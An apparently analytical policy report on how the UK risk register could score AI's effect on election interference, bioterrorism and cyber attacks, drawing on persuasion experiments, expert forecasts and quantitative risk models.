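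The UK government covers disinformation in its Chronic Risks Analysis and interference in democratic processes in its risk register. The Chronic Risks Analysis defines disinformation as false or manipulated information that somebody deliberately creates and spreads to mislead people. Like the other chronic risks, disinformation has no likelihood or impact score. The government gave interference in democratic processes its own entry in the register, as an acute risk, only in July 2026.

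### When interference counts as an event

The new entry covers attacks on election infrastructure, "deterioration of the online information space", intimidation, and hacking and leaking, with or without foreign involvement. Infosecurity Magazine quotes this definition and gives scores for four other new entries, but not for this one. The UK government's guide also names the entry without a score.

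Most of these are acts that somebody commits on a particular day, but the online information space deteriorates gradually. The entry's owner therefore has to decide how much it must deteriorate before the event counts as having happened. This deterioration is also the part of the definition that AI-generated content affects most directly.

That decision could put the entry in almost any likelihood band. Suppose, with invented figures, that over two years there is a 98% chance that a hostile state will try to influence a British vote with fake content, a 15% chance that one of its fakes will reach a million voters, and a 0.05% chance that interference will change who governs. The attempt would fall in the top band, the widely seen fake in the next band down, and the change of government in the lowest. AI can hardly raise the likelihood of an attempt because one is almost certain already. It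 could double the likelihood of a change of government caused by interference, and that event would still be in the lowest band. AI could change the score much more easily if the owner defines the event as a widely seen fake.

The electoral calendar also complicates the estimate, because the score could rise when an election falls within the assessment period, even if AI has not changed. The next UK general election need not take place until the summer of 2029, so an assessment covering the two years from July 2026 may not include one, while a two-year assessment made in 2028 will.

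The owner also lacks a baseline. The UK government considers it almost certain that foreign actors sought to interfere in the 2019 general election, but that judgement covers only the attempt. In 2020 a parliamentary report on Russia concluded that the government "had not seen or sought evidence of successful interference". The campaign group Open Britain quotes this finding in *Russian Interference in British Politics* to argue for a public inquiry. If nobody looked for successful interference, an owner can't infer from the lack of proven cases that the baseline is low.

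### From posts to votes

An influence campaign has to get through several stages before it affects an election, and AI may help with some of them much more than others.

| Quantity | What the assessor estimates |
|---|---|
| Volume | How much content the campaign produces |
| Reach | How many people see the content or talk to a chatbot that delivers it |
| Persuasive effect | How much it changes the views of the average person exposed |
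| Persistence | How much of that change lasts until polling day |
| Final effect | Whether the result changes, or how far public trust falls |

For votes, the calculation resembles the one for attacks:

*votes switched = people reached × share who switch × share of switchers who stay switched until polling day*

Volume does not appear in the formula because a post that nobody sees persuades nobody. It matters only if it increases reach.

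Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 posts before a mayoral election and reaches 50,000 voters. Of these voters, 0.5% switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, and 40% of the switchers still prefer the runner-up on polling day. The leading candidate loses 100 votes and the runner-up gains 100, so the campaign narrows the gap between them by 200.

Now suppose AI lets the campaign publish 10,000 posts. The same accounts post them to the same followers, who have no more time to read than before, so reach rises only to 60,000. The campaign moves 120 votes and narrows the gap by 240, so ten times as many posts have only 1.2 times the effect. If AI had instead increased reach tenfold, to 500,000, the campaign would have moved 1,000 votes and narrowed the gap by 2,000. That would be enough to overturn a lead of 1,500 votes, which the extra posts alone would not do.

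### Persuasion experiments

Researchers have measured persuasive effect much better than the other quantities. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The team, which included AISI researchers, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

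The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by about 9. A shift of 11.8 points could mean that average agreement rose from 50 to about 62, which is different from 12% of people changing sides. Many participants probably had weaker views on their assigned issue than voters have on their choice of party.

An assessor needs to know what a propagandist would have used instead of AI conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with an AI model to a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. These are the gains for a campaign that would otherwise have posted text of similar quality. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a conversation in the last week of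 a campaign should matter more than one held a month earlier.

The study also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Choosing each reply with a "reward model" (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

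A reward model is a second AI model, trained here on earlier conversations to predict which reply will change the user's mind most. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. With this help, a small open model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A hostile group could use such a model without an account at an AI company, so no company could monitor it for misuse.

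Using personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is reassuring because much of the public worry about AI and elections concerns messages tailored to each voter. The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

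The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to checks of 466,769 claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A more likely explanation is that a model made to keep producing claims runs out of good ones. The number of false statements is therefore a poor measure of persuasion for assessors to use. A foreign state could interfere in an election without disinformation by secretly running a chatbot that told voters only true but carefully selected facts.

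In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations had only three to five rounds.

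In the American experiment, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Lin and colleagues report that these effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Americans had been hearing about both candidates for months, which may explain the smaller shift there.

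Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggests that imbalances in the information models draw on can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. Models could therefore make more false claims in support of one side of an election than the other without anybody intending it.

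*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. Earlier systems had been no more persuasive than people on average, so an owner should treat the 2025 figures as probably too low for current models.

In all these experiments, people agreed to talk to a persuader. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. A voter who didn't know this might be less guarded, but might also leave the chat after one message.

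### Evidence from real campaigns

The 2024 elections produced fewer AI fakes than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 that went viral during the UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Counting only viral items sensibly leaves out fakes that hardly anyone saw, but it also misses private conversations with chatbots, where AI may be most persuasive.

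In a 2025 study, Wack and colleagues compared the output of a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. With the AI tools, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people who read samples in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings don't show whether the site gained readers, which is what matters in the mayoral example.

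Evidence about foreign campaigns since then comes largely from threat reports by technology companies and independent monitors, which Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, says offer only "a glimpse" of changing tactics. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. Legitimate outlets published some of the articles, which is direct evidence of the campaign's reach.

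A hundred stories is a small number by the standards of automated propaganda, but stories in a local newspaper reach people who already read and trust it, so the operatives did not have to build their own audience. The case shows that AI can help a campaign overcome the difficulty of reaching people, though it doesn't show how many read or believed the stories.

For the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project considered its count "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Solender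 (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, mentions others showing defaced Bibles and upscale dinners.

The value of these ads rose by a factor of more than 2,700, but this does not measure how much AI amplified election interference. American campaigns spent heavily on attack ads long before AI. If a campaign replaces an actor and a film crew with AI and shows the ad to the same audience, the value of AI ads rises while reach stays the same. Measuring amplification requires comparing the effect of an AI ad with that of the conventional ad it replaced. A fabricated scene may well be more damaging than an unflattering photograph, but counting ads doesn't measure the difference.

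Many of these ads may not count as interference in the British sense either. The House of Lords Library explains that the UK government distinguishes open attempts at influence from "covert and malign political interference activities". A candidate's attack ad is usually neither foreign nor covert. But the register's definition includes a deterioration of the online information space, and such an ad could contribute to that. The entry's owner would therefore have to decide how to treat similar ads in Britain.

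### The dispute over reach

The best-known case against alarm is a 2023 article, *Misinformation reloaded?*, in which Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said the supply of misinformation had never been the main limit on how much of it people consumed. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, yet most people saw few of them. Those who read a lot of misinformation tended to seek it out because it suited their politics or distrust of institutions. More or better fakes would therefore do little to increase demand, and anyone who made them would still have to distribute them.

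Much of the later evidence supports this view. The Turing Institute found few viral fakes, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal tailoring increased persuasion by less than half a point. The propaganda site that Wack and colleagues studied also fits it, because the articles became cheaper to produce but not more persuasive.

Critics reply that conversation and coordination can change how many people a campaign reaches. An ad that shifts a million people by 0.1 points each has the same total effect on opinion as 10,000 conversations that each shift one person by 10 points. At nine minutes each, those conversations would take a human volunteer 1,500 hours, or most of a working year, but an AI system could hold them all in an afternoon. AI therefore removes the shortage of people that used to limit this kind of persuasion.

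The campaign would still need 10,000 people willing to talk. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Assessors most need to know how often people reply and how long they keep talking, but they do not have those figures. If only one recipient in a thousand replied, the campaign would have to contact 10 million people to hold its 10,000 conversations.

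Many people also start such conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In a survey of American voters that Xinhua cites, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Advocacy groups on the left and right now study what chatbots say about candidates and how to influence it, and a hostile state could try the same. Anyone who succeeded would reach voters when they asked, without having to distribute anything to them.

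There is some protection against this. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But it is easier for a chatbot to reject a well-known falsehood about voting machines than to detect that several apparently independent websites have published the same new falsehood.

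Coordinated AI accounts could also increase a post's reach by exploiting social media ranking systems, which show people more of the posts that attract likes and shares. If one operator controls thousands of accounts that reply to and share each other's posts, the ranking system may count this activity as public interest and show the posts to real users. Platforms try to remove such accounts, but Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, told Xinhua that an operator can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past the moderators.

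The evidence is weakest for this part of the reply. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, but that share is another measure of volume. To show that coordinated accounts extend a post's reach, researchers would have to count the real people who saw it because of those accounts, and platforms hold most of the data they would need.

Simon, Altay and Mercier seem largely right about fake articles and images that compete for attention on the open internet. Their argument is less convincing for conversation with AI, which was hardly a mass medium when they wrote. A risk owner could reasonably multiply the persuasive effect of a conversational campaign by about 1.5, leave the effect of ordinary posts almost unchanged, and use a very wide range for reach.

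### Trust and other effects that an event score misses

An owner with good estimates for all these quantities could conclude that AI was very unlikely to change who wins the next election, and the entry could stay in a low band even if AI was damaging voters' trust in genuine material. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will believe fakes and also start to doubt what is real. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then dismiss it as AI-generated.

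Voters can't rely on chatbots to tell them whether images, audio or video are AI-generated. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots could not identify such material, even when they had made it themselves.

Doubt of this kind grows slowly. The Chronic Risks Analysis reports that trust in news among UK citizens fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, an average of more than two percentage points a year. Most of that fall came before generative AI was in wide use, so AI can't have been the main cause. If AI now lowered trust by an extra half a point a year, the loss would reach five points after ten years, but nobody would notice it in any one year's figures, and there would be no emergency whose probability a risk owner could estimate.

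The Cabinet Office warns in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* that realistic deepfakes spread fake news faster than ever and threaten to lower trust in public institutions. But the register's impact scale has no category for trust. A disputed election that caused no deaths and did not disrupt essential services would therefore be scored mainly under public behaviour, security or international relations.

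Exposing an influence operation can itself cause harm. If officials announce that a foreign state ran thousands of fake accounts, some voters may conclude that the election result was not legitimate, even if the accounts had almost no readers. Assessors who counted only switched votes would class that operation as a failure. Keeping the operation secret would avoid the immediate loss of trust but could cause a greater one if the facts came out later.

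AI could also increase trust in some sources. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis suggests that people may rely more on established news organisations, or on influencers they trust, as other information becomes less dependable. It also suggests that better media skills could make people more critical of what they read. A general fall in belief would be healthy if people had believed too much, but harmful if they stopped believing accurate reports as well. Surveys that ask only whether people trust "the news" can't distinguish between the two.

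A better measure would test every year whether people can tell true reports from false ones and whether they would act on an official warning. Willingness to act on warnings matters well beyond elections. The government notes, in its map of how disinformation interacts with other risks, that a loss of trust can hamper the response to flooding. A household that no longer believes official warnings may stay at home when it should leave, and any deaths would be recorded as the result of the flood.

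## Turning an estimated effect into likelihood and impact scores

Trials and tests measure how much AI helps with a task, such as growing cells or breaking into an office network, while a risk register scores a whole scenario. To turn a measured effect into a score, a risk owner has to judge how much of the scenario depends on that task, who would use the help, and whether the resulting change is large enough to alter the score.

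### Why doubling success at a task doesn't double the risk

Suppose AI doubles the success rate of amateurs in a laboratory. If amateurs account for a third of the risk of a biological attack, and AI helps nobody else, the other two thirds of the risk stay the same and the total rises by only a third. In general:

*change in risk = 1 + s × (k − 1)*

Here *k* is the factor by which AI improves success at the task, and *s* is the share of the baseline risk that comes from the people it helps. With *k* = 2 and *s* = ⅓, the risk rises by a factor of 1.33. It doubles only if *s* is 1, meaning every possible attacker gets the same help at a step they all have to pass.

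The risk can also rise by more than this if more people try because their odds of success have improved. If twice as many amateurs make an attempt and each is twice as likely to succeed, their part of the risk quadruples and the total doubles.

A laboratory trial can estimate *k*, but an owner needs forecasts or a model to estimate *s* and the number of people who would try.

### Asking forecasters

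In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then revised their estimates under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

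*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that the median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI had matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% assuming AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

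In the influenza case, the median fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards removed almost nine tenths of the added risk. A UK risk owner can't assume the lower figure yet, because the government hasn't decided whether to make screening compulsory.

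Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An owner still can't assume that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because participants who expected the capability after 2030 but had to imagine it in early 2026 probably also imagined faster AI progress in general. Part of the increase would then reflect everything else AI could do in that world. But AI did progress faster than the participants expected, so the owner can't go back to 0.3% either.

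The 0.3% forecast is also not a baseline without AI, because it already includes the chance that the capability arrives. A forecaster might give the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time and put the risk at 1.5% if it does. An overall forecast of 0.3% then implies a risk of about 0.17% if it doesn't. For this forecaster, the capability multiplies the risk by nine, rather than the five obtained by dividing 1.5% by 0.3%.

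A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, linked risk more directly to laboratory results. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. They also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would affect the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028.

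| Novices with AI who succeed in a repeat trial | Median forecast of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold improvement in the laboratory therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk, and a tenfold improvement roughly quadrupled it. The formula above gives nearly the same results if *s* is a third, so the forecasters answered as if about a third of the risk came from people like the trial's participants, though they never named such a share. Their definition of an outbreak included accidental as well as deliberate releases, and help for novices would do little to change the risk of an accident in a professional laboratory.

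The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the original survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people who see each other's answers also tend to converge whether or not the group is right.

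Expertise in the subject did not guarantee accuracy. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with AI and 30% of those without it would succeed, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. Superforecasters came much closer, predicting 16% and 8%. The 15 people who predicted the trial best also gave a lower outbreak risk, with a median of 0.18%. This is a reason to include general forecasters on a panel, though one trial is weak evidence, and people who predict accurately how novices will do in a laboratory may not be accurate about terrorists.

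Events are unlikely to settle the disagreement about outbreaks soon, because a decade without an outbreak would be 97% likely if the annual risk were 0.3% and still 86% likely if it were 1.5%.

The choice of participants could also bias the results. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its specialists from AI biosecurity workshops and think tanks, where people may be more worried than biologists in general. However, the superforecasters in the same study gave similar answers.

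### Modelling the attack

A model breaks the overall judgement into smaller ones that reviewers can challenge separately. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He estimated how many people have each level of training, how many of them could make a virus, how many could carry out the rest of a plan without being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He then multiplied the result by the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

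Righetti compared this baseline with a future in which AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The number of people able to carry out an attack rose about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. His central estimates show why:

| Group | Share of baseline risk | Laboratory success | Willingness to try | Group's risk |
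|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 74% | × 2 | unchanged | × 2 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 19% | × 11 | × 2 | × 22 |
| Everyone else | 6% | × 10 | × 2 | × 20 |

Trained biologists account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, and AI only doubles their success rate because many of them can already do the work. AI increases success rates most for people who contribute little to the baseline risk.

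The result also depends heavily on how willing people are to try. Righetti assumed that people in the last two groups would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the same calculation gives an increase of about fourfold. Laboratory trials cannot show which figure is right.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% a year to 0.6%. These estimates support the model less than they appear to, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures before giving their own. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study, so the two projects are not independent. The reviewers' uncertainty grew with every assumption about the real world. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic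 and a thousand for expected deaths.

The cyber models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, are more detailed. Each model divides an attack into up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The steps include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. The researchers needed figures for the steps, the attackers, their attempts and the damage, first without AI and then with increasingly capable AI.

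Murray and colleagues defined a model's ability by its benchmark results. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this on a single step of an attack. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Murray and colleagues extended the approach to whole attacks and added BountyBench as a second benchmark.

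Nine experts worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and revised their estimates. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates for this scenario alone, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts. They then ran a computer simulation that repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range for the total annual loss.

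With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove all of these increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The model of sabotage at a large infrastructure site is the closest match to the UK's water entry. In that model, the simulated experts thought that existing AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Given AISI's recent results on simulated networks, an owner in December 2026 should probably start from the estimates for the more capable AI.

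Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of how the method calculates means. To find the mean of a quantity such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues add the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then divide by six. If the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with a range of 5 to 100, the mean is about 24. If the estimate with AI is 12 attackers, with a range of 8 to 20, the mean is about 13. The best guess has gone up, but the calculated risk has almost halved because the range no longer includes very high values.

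Using an AI model in place of human experts may also have made the results too low. Both assessed the ransomware scenario, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model's probability estimates were close to the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

Some of the links to benchmarks are also weak. Murray and colleagues tied the chance that a victim pays a ransom to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how good the attackers' encryption is, though they acknowledged that neither of their benchmarks was ideal for this. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, which leaves out the effect of safeguards. They recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is good advice for risk owners.

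The models produce an expected loss in dollars per year, so even perfect numbers would need converting into likelihood and impact scores. An expected loss of $100 million could mean 1,000 attacks that cost $100,000 each or a 1% chance of one that costs $10 billion, and these would get very different scores in a risk register. The register's owner should instead take the number of successful attacks from the model. In the ransomware baseline, 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year and succeed 6.4% of the time, which gives 128 successes. At least one success a year is practically certain even without AI, so AI can't raise the likelihood score. Models of rare attacks are more useful for a register, but they are based on less data.

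### From a percentage to a likelihood band

An owner who has estimated the number of successes per year can calculate the chance of at least one within the register's period:

*chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−successes per year × years)*

The constant *e* is about 2.718. The four-step attack from the earlier example succeeded 0.008 times a year at the baseline, twice as often if AI improved the easy steps, and four times as often if it improved the hardest one. Over the two years that the UK uses for malicious risks, the results are:

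| Successes per year | Chance in two years | Likelihood band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1.6% | 1 to 5% | 3 |
| 0.016 | 3.1% | 1 to 5% | 3 |
| 0.032 | 6.2% | 5 to 25% | 4 |

The attack can become twice as likely without any change in its score. How often this happens depends on the width of the bands. The three middle ones each span a factor of five. In the 1 to 5% band, a doubling changes the score only if the baseline is above 2.5%. If the baseline is equally likely to lie anywhere in the band on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance, the chance of this is log 2 ÷ log 5, or 43%. The same calculation works for other factors:

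| Increase in likelihood | Chance that the score changes |
|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 18% |
| 1.5 times | 25% |
| 2 times | 43% |
| 3 times | 68% |
| 5 times | 100% |

An unchanged score is therefore poor evidence that AI has had no effect, and a changed score may reflect only a small effect. A likelihood that rises from 4.9% to 5.1% moves up a band, while one that quadruples from 1.1% to 4.4% stays in the same band.

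The lowest and highest likelihood bands are even less sensitive. A risk whose likelihood grows a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, keeps the lowest score, and one already above 25% cannot score any higher. The lowest band is more worrying because it may contain attacks that only a few people can carry out today but that AI could make much more common.

The epidemic forecasts happen to fit the bands neatly. Converted to two years, on the assumption that the annual risk stays the same, the specialists' medians are:

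| Assumption | Per year | Over two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 |
| AI matches leading virologists | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 2.5% | 3 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |

The two-year conversion suits deliberate attacks. Over the five years used for accidents, annual likelihoods of 0.3% and 1.5% would become 1.5% and 7.3%, and both likelihood scores would rise by one. If a forecast covers attacks and accidents together, the risk owner has to separate them before converting it.

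Righetti plotted his estimates on the UK register's grid to show what a rise in risk would look like there. His central estimate of the likelihood over a two-year period rises from 0.3% to 2.1%, which moves the likelihood score from 2 to 3. But his 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.3% to 24%, which covers nearly all of the three middle likelihood bands.

### Why a global forecast can't go straight into a national register

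A UK owner shouldn't copy the 3.0% into the register, because the forecast is about a different event and counts deaths anywhere in the world. The UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, spread evenly, about 800 of them would be in the UK. That is above the limit of 200 for a moderate impact but far below the harm in the register's pandemic entry. An attack that killed 500 people in Manchester and then died out would also exceed the moderate limit, but it wouldn't count in the forecast at all.

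The owner therefore also needs to estimate the chance that such an epidemic would harm the UK as badly as the scenario describes. If that chance is 20%, the likelihood falls from 0.6% to 0.12% without the AI capability and from 3.0% to 0.6% with it. The scores fall from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2, but the amplification factor is still five. The factor therefore carries over from a global forecast to a national entry better than the percentages do.

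The global factor doesn't always apply unchanged to an individual country. Gandhi and colleagues suggest judging a country's exposure to chemical and biological attacks partly by the presence of extremist groups and the availability of materials, expertise and equipment. They count DNA order screening among the measures that help a country adapt. If would-be attackers in one country can't get the materials, better advice from AI will raise the risk there by less than the global factor.

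### When the worst case gets worse

The owner can raise the likelihood score if AI makes the recorded scenario more frequent. But if AI makes a worse event possible, both scores may stay the same, because they refer to the scenario as the owner wrote it.

Suppose the water entry describes an attack that cuts off one company's customers. The owner knows that attackers might disable three companies at once, but has left this out as too unlikely. AI then makes it easier to attack several companies together. With invented figures:

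| Outcome within two years | Deaths | Likelihood before | Likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company loses its supply | 100 | 10% | 12% |
| Three companies lose their supplies together | 600 | 0.5% | 3% |

The expected number of deaths has more than doubled, from 13 to 30. But the register shows no change, because the entry covers only the first row, where the likelihood stays in the 5 to 25% band and the impact stays moderate.

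The owner could rewrite the scenario to describe the attack on three companies, which at 3% would be hard to dismiss as an unlikely extreme. The impact score would rise, but the likelihood score would fall from 4 to 3. Someone comparing the two editions might conclude that attacks on water companies had become less likely, when both kinds had become more likely.

Before Covid-19, UK pandemic plans relied on one fixed scenario, a reasonable worst case that the Cabinet Office says assumed influenza. The government has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. Covid-19 was a different kind of event from the one planned for, and AI could likewise change the kind of attack as well as its severity.

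The impact score can miss some of the harm AI adds, even within the scenario. The UK government explains in its 2026 guide that the most severe consequences across the seven kinds of harm drive the score. If an attack already scores highly for disrupting essential services, AI could double its economic cost without changing the overall score.

### Ranges, extra scenarios and a record of AI's share

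Owners could make smaller changes visible by reporting how likely each band is. For the attack whose likelihood AI doubled from 1.6% to 3.1%, suppose the owner is 90% sure that the true figure lies between a fifth of the best estimate and five times it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 5% rises from 12% to 31%. The score is 3 both times, but a minister might well want to know that the chance that it should be 4 or higher has more than doubled. The lines around each point on the UK's published grid don't show how much of the uncertainty lies on each side of a band boundary.

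Scoring several scenarios for each risk would deal with the water example, because attacks on one company and on three would have separate scores and the sixfold rise in the second would be visible. The register already does something similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which it divides by scale. The Cabinet Office is considering multiple scenarios in a review of the classified assessment's method. The government will implement the review's lessons from 2027 but hasn't committed to this change. More scenarios would mean more work for owners and outside panels, and owners would have to define them so that a severe attack didn't also count as a mild one.

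Neither change would show how much AI contributes to a risk. To show this, each entry would need a separate note giving the likelihood before and after AI's effect, the date of the AI systems considered and the evidence for the difference. The entry's next owner could then update the estimate without counting AI's effect twice. This requirement would fit well in the UK's existing rule on evidencing chronic risks.

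AI's share of an increase in likelihood is hard to work out when something else has changed too. Suppose an attack's likelihood rises from 1% to 4% because AI has doubled it and worsening relations with a hostile state have doubled it again. Without AI the likelihood would be 2%, so AI seems responsible for two of the three added percentage points. By the same reasoning, the worsening relations also seem responsible for two points, so the two contributions add up to four points even though the likelihood rose by only three.

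Murray and colleagues avoid this by dividing the increase on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add together. Two factors that each double the likelihood then get half the credit each. If AI had tripled the likelihood and the worsening relations had raised it by half, AI's share would be 73%. The owner should record the factor of three along with the share, because the next update will need the factor.

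## Adding up AI's effect across many scenarios

Even a risk register that recorded AI's effect on every entry would list those effects separately. Each department scores its own risks, so no one is responsible for noticing when several departments raise their estimates because of the same AI model. In its 2023 assessment of generative AI, the UK government wrote that the risks were "likely to compound and influence other risks" and that the aggregate risk was "significant". It did not quantify the aggregate risk or give a method for doing so.

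### Ten events with a common cause

Suppose a register lists ten events, each with a 5% chance of happening within two years. If the events are independent, the chance that three or more happen is about 1.2%.

Now suppose the events have a common cause, a single development that raises the likelihood of several of them at the same time. There is a 10% chance of an AI advance that raises each event's likelihood to 32%. Without the advance, each has a likelihood of 2%. Each event still has a 5% chance overall (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), so the register looks the same, but the chance of three or more events is now about 6.8%.

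| Events within two years | Independent | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 73.7% |
| One | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Two | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Five or more (included in the row above) | 0.006% | 1.9% |

The expected number of events is 0.5 in both cases. The common cause makes two years without any events more likely, but it also makes a disastrous two years more likely, so a quiet period is less reassuring than it seems.

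Emergencies compete for the same people and equipment, so several at once can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. The common cause therefore matters as well as the average harm. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that Britain had excellent special forces, intelligence services and emergency responders, but not many of them. He said the government tends to call on them every time and ends up trying to use the same capability "more times than it can bear".

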